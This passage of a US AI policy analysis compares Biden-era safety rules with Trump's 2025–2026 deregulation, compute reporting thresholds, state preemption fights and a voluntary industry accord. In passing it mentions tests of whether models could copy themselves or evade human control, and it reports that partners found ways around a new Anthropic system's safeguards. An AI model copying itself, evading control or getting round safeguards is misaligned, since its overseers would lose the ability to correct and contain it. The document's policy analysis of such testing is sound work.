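
Biden mentioned leadership only in the order's principles on innovation and on America's role in the world. Under innovation, he listed what would help the United States lead, such as education, research, skilled immigrants and a market in which small developers can compete. He did not include safety testing, although the word "responsible" hints at it. The order therefore only weakly supports the claim that safety helps a country lead.

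It offers more support for the claim about rules. Biden promised to build safeguards and promote them to other nations, "including our competitors". He did not make this promise depend on the United States staying ahead in models.

The other six principles protect people whether or not that helps the country lead. Suppose a bank's AI system unfairly refused loans to some groups but gave the bank an advantage over foreign competitors. The principles on civil rights and consumers would still count against it. Under the commission's argument from confidence alone, the system would be a problem only if people stopped trusting it.

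Testing AI systems before use can delay them. Biden wanted to address the risks of AI "without unduly reducing" its benefits, but he did not specify how much delay would be too much, or suggest that America could wait because it was ahead.

### Early warning in the 2024 memorandum

The memorandum comes closest to the claim that a lead gives a country time. In section 1, the Biden administration placed AI in a line of military technologies that includes radar, nuclear propulsion and the Global Positioning System. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, made a similar comparison in a speech, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the Washington research institute CSIS.

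The administration credited national security institutions with pioneering those earlier technologies, but acknowledged that the recent shift in AI had happened mostly outside government. Private companies therefore held the lead in models. To give up two months of that lead for safety, the administration would have needed the companies' consent or the legal power to compel them, and the testing it set up was voluntary.

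Section 1 also presents safety as a reason to hurry. The administration warned that without "responsible speed" the United States could lose ground to competitors, and that losing its technological edge would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide". Someone who believes that a lead allows caution could accept this argument, provided the lead is longer than the delay caused by being cautious.

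In section 2, the administration set three objectives for the United States: to lead the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to work with allies on international governance. It would judge success partly by American technology and partly by American leadership in "developing effective global norms", which repeats the claim that a leader can set the rules.

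Much of section 3 is about strengthening and protecting the lead, through skilled immigration, more computing power and better defences against foreign spies. The administration also used the section to explain its claim that testing preserves American leadership. It wrote that the United States had historically led the world in developing tests and standards as well as new capabilities, and that these had supported the global adoption of new technologies.

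The commission wanted tests that would give American commanders and the politicians who funded them confidence in AI. The administration applied the same argument to worldwide adoption. It gave no example of a technology that had spread because of American testing, so its claim is plausible but unsupported.

The administration came closest to arguing that a lead allows caution at the start of section 3. It wrote that American leadership lets like-minded countries and organisations reduce risks together and "prioritize vital research", but it did not explain how. Perhaps others adopt the leader's standards, or American agencies share their tests with allies.

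Another possible reading is that countries under less pressure to catch up can assign more of their researchers to safety. This would support the claim about time, and it is consistent with the word "prioritize", since giving one thing priority usually means doing less of another. But the administration did not say that the vital research was about safety, or that new models should wait for it.

It also listed "avoiding strategic surprise" among the benefits of leadership. A lead does provide time in this sense. For example, if American developers build a model that can find and attack flaws in banking software six months before any Chinese developer can, banks and government agencies have up to six months to repair the flaws before a hostile state has a similar tool. They can use that time even if no developer delays a release. A rival could shorten it by stealing the model, so the memorandum's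 measures against espionage also protect the time available for repairs.

Using a lead in AI to get early warning can require the opposite policy from using it to delay. A government that wants as much warning as possible has a reason to go faster, because its developers would then discover dangerous capabilities sooner. A developer that holds back its next model for three months gives its rivals three months to catch up. The memorandum supports early warning, but its first three sections contain no argument for using the lead to delay.

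### Speed and safety without a ranking

Sullivan presented the memorandum at the National Defense University in Washington on the day Biden signed it, in a speech published as *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). His message was largely about speed. The Jakarta Post's *US unveils national security plan to step up use of AI* (2024) quoted him as saying that the United States had to be "faster in deploying AI" for national security than its rivals. FedScoop reported his warning that without quicker and wider deployment "we risk squandering our hard-earned lead".

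Sullivan argued that making AI secure and trustworthy would "enable us to move faster, not slow us down", according to GovCIO Media's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI*. He explained that "uncertainty breeds caution", because officials who doubt a system is safe and reliable are slower to try it.

Sullivan saw caution as a drawback of not knowing whether a system worked, and he thought safety research would reduce it. The argument that a lead allows caution, by contrast, treats caution as a benefit.

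The administration can be criticized for promising both speed and safety without ranking them. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), an official said the aims were to "maintain our edge over rivals" and build effective safeguards at the same time. Bloomberg's *White House Urges Agencies To Adopt AI for Military, Spy Use* (2024) reported that Sullivan also wanted to extend the lead while managing the risks.

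These statements do not help an official who has to choose between safety testing and staying ahead. Suppose evaluators need six more weeks to find out whether a new American model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a Chinese developer is about to release a competing model. Sections 1 to 3 of the memorandum give reasons both to finish the test and to stay ahead, but they do not settle whether the American release should wait.

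In CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, the analyst Hanna Dohmen said the memorandum was partly meant to stop rivals such as China from using AI to undermine American competitiveness. Outside groups suspected that the pursuit of leadership might crowd out safety. Three months before the memorandum appeared, more than a dozen civil society groups asked Sullivan and other officials for robust safeguards, according to SpaceDaily. They complained that the public knew little about the AI that intelligence and law enforcement agencies were already using, and they feared for privacy and civil rights.

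Sullivan's argument that trustworthy systems get adopted sooner has some merit. He mostly wanted the government to use AI faster, whereas pre-release testing applied to companies' new models. The Pentagon could adopt existing models faster without rushing those tests. The administration also put safeguards first in some cases. It wrote that any use of AI "must respect democratic values", and the framework it published alongside the memorandum prohibited certain uses, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported.

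But his answer does not resolve the six-week case, because the test would still delay the model's release, even though passing it might make customers trust the model more. In 2021, the NSCAI had at least proposed a place to settle such conflicts. Its draft order would have created a Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the vice president, to balance security, economic and technological considerations.

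Biden's officials had little time to settle these conflicts in practice. AIP pointed out that most of the memorandum's deadlines would fall after Biden left office, so the next administration could decide how much of it to carry out. Even the 90-day deadlines fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump returned to office.

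## Regulation as a threat to leadership, 2025

Biden's officials believed that safeguards would help America lead in AI. Within six months of taking office, Trump's officials were describing most rules as an obstacle to leadership. They made this change through a revocation, an executive order, a speech and a plan. The plan still kept a good deal of Biden's safety work, for reasons similar to those of Biden's officials.

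### The revocation and the policy of dominance

Trump revoked the 2023 order in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which opens with complaints about diversity programmes and open borders, not about AI. By his own count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, he cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day.

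Trump gave his reasons concerning AI three days later in Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register printed on 31 January. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The only requirement it stated for AI systems was that they be free from ideological bias and "engineered social agendas", and it did not mention accidents or misuse.

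Trump also gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies, 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. If an agency could not cancel one of Biden's measures at once, it had to grant every exemption the measure allowed in the meantime.

A government that changes its goal from leadership to dominance can have less time for safety even if its lead stays the same. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead in models. A government content to stay two months ahead can spend six months on testing, but one that wants to stay seven months ahead can spend only one. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with an even more demanding goal, Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It is hard to name a lead that would meet this standard and still leave time for testing.

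Biden's 2024 memorandum on safe and trustworthy AI formally stayed in effect more than 16 months longer than his 2023 order, alongside Trump's policy of dominance. Biden had issued the memorandum to fulfil a section of that order, according to the text in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), so it fell within the review that Trump ordered in January 2025. But Trump did not replace it until 5 June 2026, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

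### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the new reasoning to world leaders and technology executives at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, saying he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Mintz, lists his four priorities: making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and helping workers benefit from AI.

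Vance said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, a favourable commentary by Hodges (2025), quotes his assurance that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

Vance argued that restricting AI would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations and, separately, that it would unfairly benefit established companies. The second argument does not depend on competition with China or any other country.

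He said that the United States "is the leader in AI" and has every part of the industry, from advanced chip design to applications, according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. He spoke only three weeks after DeepSeek released R1, which Trump had called a wake-up call.

The free-market R Street Institute welcomed the speech. Its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* described the speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle in favour of "permissionless innovation". A strict precautionary principle requires a developer to show that a new product is safe before selling it, while permissionless innovation lets the developer go ahead unless someone shows that the product is harmful. The choice matters a great deal for frontier models because engineers often cannot explain what these models do, and if neither the developer nor the government can prove its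 case, the one with the burden of proof loses.

### The Plan's premises and pillars

The Action Plan was the administration's fullest account of its reasoning. Dean Ball, an adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), was its main staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. Kratsios, the OSTP director, signed it with Sacks and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. Officials had received more than 10,000 responses to a public request for ideas, and CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI* found many of their recommendations in the plan.

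The White House based the Plan on four premises:

1. The United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.
2. The country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.
3. America is ahead in models, computing hardware and data centre construction, but its energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid.
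4. Private companies drive innovation, and unnecessary rules hold them back.

The Plan's first pillar, on innovation, follows mainly from the premise about private companies. It combines deregulation with support for research, open models, and the use of AI in business and government. The Plan argues that slow adoption, rather than a shortage of good models, is holding the country back. It attributes slow adoption partly to complex regulation, but also to distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". The 2021 commission had similarly argued that people will not use systems they do not trust.

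The second pillar covers infrastructure: data centres, chip factories, the electricity grid and the workers to build them. The third covers diplomacy and security. The Plan aims to turn the American advantage into "an enduring global alliance" by exporting chips, models and software to friendly countries, while keeping the most advanced chips from adversaries. This is its clearest statement of what the administration would use a lead for, which is to win customers and allies. The Plan does not discuss using the lead to allow more time for safety.

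America's AI Action Plan relied mainly on an analogy to support the premise that the largest AI industry would set global standards, saying that America had to win the AI race "just like we won the space race". The analogy is weak because AI has no agreed finishing line. America could and did slow down after reaching the Moon, but AI developers release new models every few months. The largest industry also does not always set the rules. Many American companies follow European data protection law around the world, although Europe's technology industry is smaller than America's.

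### What the Plan set out to remove

The deregulatory measures reach well beyond frontier models. The main ones were for:

- OSTP to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI;
- OMB to work with all agencies to revise or repeal rules and guidance that do so unnecessarily;
- agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding discretionary funds;
- the Federal Communications Commission to assess whether state AI laws interfere with its work;
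- the Federal Trade Commission to review investigations begun under Biden, and to seek changes to past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation";
- the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks;
- agencies to simplify environmental permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants.

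America's AI Action Plan was more moderate on state laws than some later measures. It proposed withholding funds from states with burdensome rules, but said Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation.

On the day of the launch, Trump signed three executive orders that gave parts of the Plan legal force within the government. They covered ideological neutrality in the language models that agencies buy, faster construction of data centres, and exports of American AI. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* reported that OMB had 120 days to write guidance on neutrality and that agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures. None of the orders covered the Plan's research on AI safety or its tests for dangerous capabilities.

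The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations in the plan. By 27 August 2026, the government had completed a public output for seven, partly implemented 54 and begun work on nine. Outsiders could not verify the status of the other 33.

OSTP issued its request about burdensome rules in September 2025, and the administration later challenged state AI laws. Two data centre projects entered a federal permitting process meant to be faster, but the Wilson Center found no evidence yet that permits took less time. The Commerce Department received 78 applications for its export programme but had not named any it would support.

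### What the Plan offered on safety

The Plan contains more safety work than one might expect from Vance's speech. It specified no funding amount for any of the measures below, and almost none had a date.

| Safety measure | Deadline | Legal force | Progress by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency | None | None | In June 2026 Trump told national security agencies to prioritise similar research |
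| Guidelines, test sites and meetings to improve AI evaluations | Meetings at least twice a year | None | The National Science Foundation funded test sites for farming, transport and other uses |
| Tests of frontier models for national security risks | None | None for developers | CAISI published tests of Chinese models; Trump created a voluntary scheme for American ones |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | None | A condition of federal research funding, once in force | The Wilson Center found no new enforcement system |
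| Preparation for AI failures and attacks | None | None | The Wilson Center's review gives no result |

The robustness measures are meant to produce systems that keep working when someone tries to deceive them. The White House also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security flaws and for how well their owners could control them. It suggested that regulators should "over time" explore using evaluation results when they apply existing law to AI. A bad result might then have legal consequences, although the proposal would not create any new duty.

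The Plan comes closest to arguing that a lead allows caution in its reasoning for the national security tests. It says that because America leads in capabilities, the dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. The 2024 memorandum had hinted at the same early warning, and the Plan does not argue for using the lead to delay a release either.

The Wilson Center considered CAISI's published tests of Chinese models a working evaluation programme, but found no public evidence of how agencies used the findings when buying AI or protecting infrastructure.

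The biosecurity measure is the strictest in the Plan. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a malicious customer could use it to build a dangerous virus. Suppliers can screen orders by checking both the sequence and the customer. A 2024 framework already requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers that attest to screening. The Plan calls for enforcement instead of "voluntary attestation", and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers so that someone turned away by one company cannot order from another. The Wilson Center found no public evidence of either, though it noted that some work might be secret.

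To prepare for AI failures, America's AI Action Plan proposed adding AI to the government's plans for responding to cyberattacks and creating a centre where operators of power grids, hospitals and other vital services could share warnings. In June 2026, Trump's new memorandum on AI and national security defined "AI incident response" but did not use the term anywhere else in its public text. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may cover the subject.

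The Wilson Center concluded that agencies had done best where they could fulfil a recommendation by publishing something. This favours deregulation, since an agency can withdraw guidance with a short notice, whereas a safety programme needs researchers and money. The review lists about $1.9 billion for the grid, $400 million for automated laboratories and $50 million for retraining workers, but no figure for safety research, which also suggests where the priorities lay. However, the data centres and power lines that officials plainly wanted were also unfinished, so unfinished safety work does not prove that they lacked interest in it.

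### The case for speed

The best argument for the Plan is that it could make AI safer by spreading American systems. Hospitals, banks and governments around the world will adopt AI whatever Washington does, and their most advanced options are American or Chinese. If American systems are safer, the world is better off using them. In that case, rules that slow American companies could do harm by sending customers to Chinese ones.

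The Plan made part of this argument, calling a failure to meet foreign demand "an unforced error" that would turn countries towards America's rivals, though it emphasised dependence on Chinese technology more than accidents. Kratsios told a meeting of Asian and Pacific governments in 2025 that the real AI revolution would come from what people did with frontier systems. In January 2026, he reduced the Plan to three priorities for Congress: fewer barriers to innovation, energy dominance and exports. Sacks had already warned that too much regulation could hand the market to China.

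Whether speed makes the world safer depends on how many customers it wins and how much safety it costs. Suppose American systems cause two serious incidents a year per million users, Chinese systems cause six, and American companies supply 60% of users. The average is:

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6

Suppose the United States removes some safety rules and its share rises to 70%. If American systems remain as safe as before, the average falls to 3.2. But if their incident rate rises from two to three, the average rises to 3.9 and the world is worse off. The two effects cancel out when the American rate reaches about 2.6. The Plan does not estimate how many customers any rule had cost or how many incidents it had prevented.

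The average safety of the systems people use is also a poor guide to rare disasters, because one model could help someone release a deadly virus even if most of the world uses safer ones. The premise that American systems are safer is also uncertain for this kind of risk. American developers may have better safeguards, but they also build the most capable models, which could do the most damage if those safeguards fail.

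Open-weight models show both the strengths and the weaknesses of the case against regulation. Most of the leading ones are Chinese, and the White House feared that such models could become global standards in business and research. It therefore wanted strong American alternatives, which would also help startups and organisations with sensitive data. But a developer cannot recall an open model after people have downloaded it. According to the Wilson Center, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers open models inherently unsafe, while Nvidia and other companies formed an alliance to support them. Anthropic sells closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run both kinds, so each has a commercial interest in its position.

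The argument about incumbents also has some merit. If complying with a rule costs $5 million a year, that is half of a company's $10 million annual budget, but only 0.05% of a $10 billion budget. A rule can therefore protect large companies from competition even if they complain about it.

But the 2023 order is a poor example of this problem. Its duty to share test results applied to developers of the most capable systems, so it would not have burdened a company that had $10 million. The Plan, however, objected to the rules that might follow the order, which it said "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Trump revoked the order after less than 15 months, so nobody can know whether such a regime would have followed.

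Another argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. America's AI Action Plan states that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". A legal requirement to run particular tests could become useless once every new model passes them. A critic, however, would see the same ignorance as a reason for caution. Research can resolve this disagreement only if it produces results before dangerous models are built, so the plan's missing dates and budgets matter.

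*Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2026) describes a White House that regarded the success of American technology companies as vital to both the economy and national security. On that assumption, a burden on those companies weakens the country, so almost any rule is hard to justify. In practice the administration made exceptions. It put security ahead of exports in June 2026, when, according to the Wilson Center, it temporarily restricted foreigners' access to a new Anthropic system after the company's partners reported ways around the system's safeguards.

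### What survived of the 2024 memorandum

Despite the change of tone, the Action Plan shares many of its subjects with Biden's 2024 memorandum.

| Subject | 2024 memorandum | 2025 Action Plan | Did it survive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main aim | Lead in "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | Win a race for global dominance | Only the wish to lead |
| Early warning | A leader avoids strategic surprise | American models give a preview of foreign dangers | Yes |
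| Tests of frontier models | Voluntary tests before release, starting with at least two models within 180 days | Tests in partnership with developers | Yes, without numbers or dates |
| Subjects of those tests | Cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks, autonomous behaviour, and civil rights | Cyber risks and weapons, plus hidden flaws and foreign influence in rivals' systems | Mostly, but not civil rights or autonomous behaviour |
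| Safety research | A priority for eight agencies | A programme led by the Pentagon's research agency | Yes |
| Biosecurity | Better tools for screening DNA orders, and guidance for researchers | Enforceable screening for institutions with federal research funding | Yes, in a stricter form on paper |
| Skilled foreign workers | Easier entry as a national security priority | No measure on immigration | No |
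| Data centres | Faster permits, consistent with climate goals | Faster permits, with a rejection of "radical climate dogma" | Yes, without the climate goals |
| Protection from theft | Help for companies against foreign spies | Help for companies against hackers and insiders | Yes |
| International bodies | Build shared norms for safe AI | Oppose burdensome rules and Chinese influence | Participation, with a different aim |
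| Reports on model safety | To the president at least once a year | None | No |

The loss of deadlines and reports may matter more than the loss of any one subject. Biden had told the AI Safety Institute to report each year on its test results, any risks developers needed to reduce, and whether the fixes worked. The first report was due on 21 July 2025, two days before the Action Plan appeared. Without regular reports, a president is less likely to learn that a voluntary safety programme is failing.

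When Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026, he again kept some of its technical safety work. The White House required national security agencies to use AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defined controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Military and intelligence leaders had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. Trump also continued the effort to protect developers from theft and extended it to the copying of models by distillation. He referred to American civil liberties and the privacy of American citizens, whereas Biden had repeatedly mentioned human rights.

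Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the new memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. EPIC's criticism is fairer on rights than on reliability, since Trump did require agencies to test the systems they adopt.

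Under Biden, Sullivan had also wanted faster adoption, but he expected safeguards to help. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that had slowed adoption. He asked agencies to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay" and to test AI systems rigorously. Like Biden's officials, he did not say which should take priority when the two conflict.

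## Duties on developers, from compulsory reporting to a voluntary accord

Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government what they were building and how it had performed in safety tests. Trump ended the requirement less than 15 months later. By December 2026 no federal requirement had replaced it, but six companies had signed a voluntary accord and Trump's task force was considering whether to make some reporting mandatory again.

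### What section 4.2 required

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to secure supplies during the Korean War. The Act lets a president collect information from companies about what they produce. To bring AI under the Act, Biden described the reports as a way to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", according to the order's text in the Federal Register. This stretched the Act's purpose, which is mainly to ensure the country has enough of something, while Biden mostly wanted to know whether models were dangerous. But the two concerns overlap, because the armed forces cannot count on a supply of AI if nobody has checked whether it works or whether a foreign government has stolen it.

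The commerce secretary had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to make developers report:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, and how they guarded them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers, and what the company had done to reduce the risks.

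NIST was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could copy itself, exploit flaws in software, influence events through software tools, or help people make biological weapons. A company that had run no such tests had nothing to report. Section 4.2 did not require developers to wait for a government response before releasing a model, and it gave the government no power to stop a release.

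Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Under a separate emergency power, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

### The thresholds in practice

The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". Biden defined these partly by what they could do, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Before training a model, developers cannot be sure what it will be able to do, but they know how much computing power they plan to use. Biden therefore set three thresholds for computing power, which applied until the Commerce Department chose its own.

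| What a company had | Reporting threshold |
| --- | --- |
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have not published how much computation they used to train their leading models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of Biden's threshold. It estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^26, four times the threshold. By these estimates, the computation used to train a leading model grew twentyfold in 23 months, or nearly fivefold a year, so the threshold was only about a year's growth above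 GPT-4.

The duty covered training in progress as well as finished models, so it should have applied to xAI while the company was training Grok 3, even though the model came out a month after Trump revoked the order.

A cluster exactly at the speed threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need this long to train a model at the general threshold:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

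Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of the theoretical maximum speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At that rate the same run takes about 29 days, and a run the size of Grok 3's takes nearly four months. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision then standard for training, so a cluster needed about 100,000 of them to meet the cluster threshold. At a lower precision each chip is about twice as fast, and 50,000 would have been enough. The order did not specify a precision, which left companies some room to argue about whether a cluster met the threshold.

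A cluster a tenth of that size could train the same model in about ten months without its owner having to report the hardware, though the developer would still have had to report the model. The cluster threshold covered a different gap, because officials could use those reports to identify a developer that had not disclosed its training.

The biological threshold was one-thousandth of the general one. Biden's order did not include a reason for the difference, but a specialised model can be good at designing proteins without being able to write essays or computer code, so it needs far less computation to become dangerous. The lower threshold affected smaller companies. The start-up EvolutionaryScale said it had used about 10^24 operations to train ESM3, a protein model it announced in June 2024. That was ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

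The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report information, including test results, and the Commerce Department ran a pilot survey that year. Neither published the companies' answers, so outsiders cannot tell what the tests found or whether officials acted on the results.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to keep the reporting duty in place. Companies would have reported every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to begin within six months. The bureau had not finalized the rule when Biden left office, and the rule lost its basis when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

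### From federal reports to state laws

Trump described the 2023 order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register. That is strong language, given that the order's main duty on developers could not delay a release.

With the federal duty gone, states became the main source of new rules for developers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills of all kinds introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast. The most important law for frontier models was California's SB 53, signed in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that Biden had set federally and Trump had removed. These developers must report critical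 safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

Republicans in Congress had already tried to stop the states in the spring of 2025, when they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China in the AI race. Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, led the effort to remove it because she wanted states to remain free to protect children and musicians. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, though the margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. Still, few senators thought competition with China justified ten years without state laws when Congress was offering no federal rules in return.

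### Executive Order 14365

Five months later, Trump tried to achieve something similar without Congress. In Executive Order 14365 he wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies could win only if they were free from "cumbersome regulation". He did not name China. He made three complaints about state laws:

- Fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups.
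- Some states make companies build ideological bias into their models.
- Some states regulate business beyond their own borders.

Only the complaint about compliance has much to do with the AI race. Trump's one example of a bad law was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The paperwork might well burden a company that sells hiring software in Denver, but the law would hardly slow the training of a frontier model. It could have an indirect effect if lower sales left developers with less money for research.

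Besides creating the task force to sue states and restricting their broadband money, Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify onerous state laws. Other agencies had to consider whether they could withhold grants from states that passed or enforced such laws. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI.

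Trump's 2025 revocation ended one federal reporting duty, but he was willing to consider another if it displaced state rules. He later told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override state standards.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) missed its 11 March 2026 deadline to issue a statement explaining when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful answers. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed version, under which a law like Colorado's would be invalid where it conflicted with federal rules. The civil liberties group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law, Broadband Breakfast reported.

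After xAI and the Justice Department sued, Colorado's legislature rewrote the 2024 Act before any court had decided the matter. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed the replacement, which is based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The administration may therefore have weakened a state law without showing that it had the power to override one. But the suits only partly explain the change, because Colorado had already postponed the Act in August 2025, before Trump's order.

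### Which state laws stood, and what Congress offered

By late November 2026, no court had ruled on the FTC's theory or in the Justice Department's suits, so state laws remained in force unless the states themselves changed them. California kept SB 53. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

The White House proposed a national standard on 20 March 2026. Matt Schruers, president of the trade group CCIA, said the proposal "underscores the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership", but warned that an overly restrictive approach might invite legal challenges. The privacy group EPIC called the proposal "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

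Members of Congress then tried to combine limits on the states with new federal duties. In June, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, the bill would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models."

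Three years is much longer than the American lead in models, which Epoch AI has never measured at more than 14 months. A ban of that length could affect the outcome of the race if rules slow developers enough to matter, but otherwise it could leave states unable to respond to several generations of new models. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, argued against such a ban in a December debate, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia had proposed a Utah bill to make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 but planned to bring it back.

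The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, originally barred states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate companies that merely use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. In November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, outlined a version with "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident and a state gave them three, the state's deadline would stand. If federal law set a ceiling instead, the federal deadline would replace the state's.

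A federal floor, which states could exceed, would not give companies the single rulebook they want. At the December debate, Schruers said the aim was a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". Alan Butler of EPIC thought Congress could provide such an approach by matching the strongest state protections. CCIA has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption it assumes would follow.

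National security can also be a reason for Congress to regulate more. A race with China can justify a single federal policy, but it doesn't follow that the policy should be light. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argued that Congress rather than the states should act decisively, because AI is central to security and foreign relations. In November, the National Governors Association similarly wanted the federal government to oversee national and international risks, but it wanted states to keep their authority over how people use AI in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

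The midterm elections made federal duties more likely but not certain. Nearly a month after the vote, it was unclear what the Democratic majorities would do about AI. Lau and colleagues put the margins at 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats are short of the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and far short of the two-thirds needed in both chambers to override Trump's veto. They had published several plans before the election. On one day in October, a House Democrat proposed to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

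### The White House accord

Trump preferred promises from the companies. On 29 September 2026, after some of their leaders had called for a slower pace, he signed the White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text, which commits each company to four layers of oversight:

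1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls.
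4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

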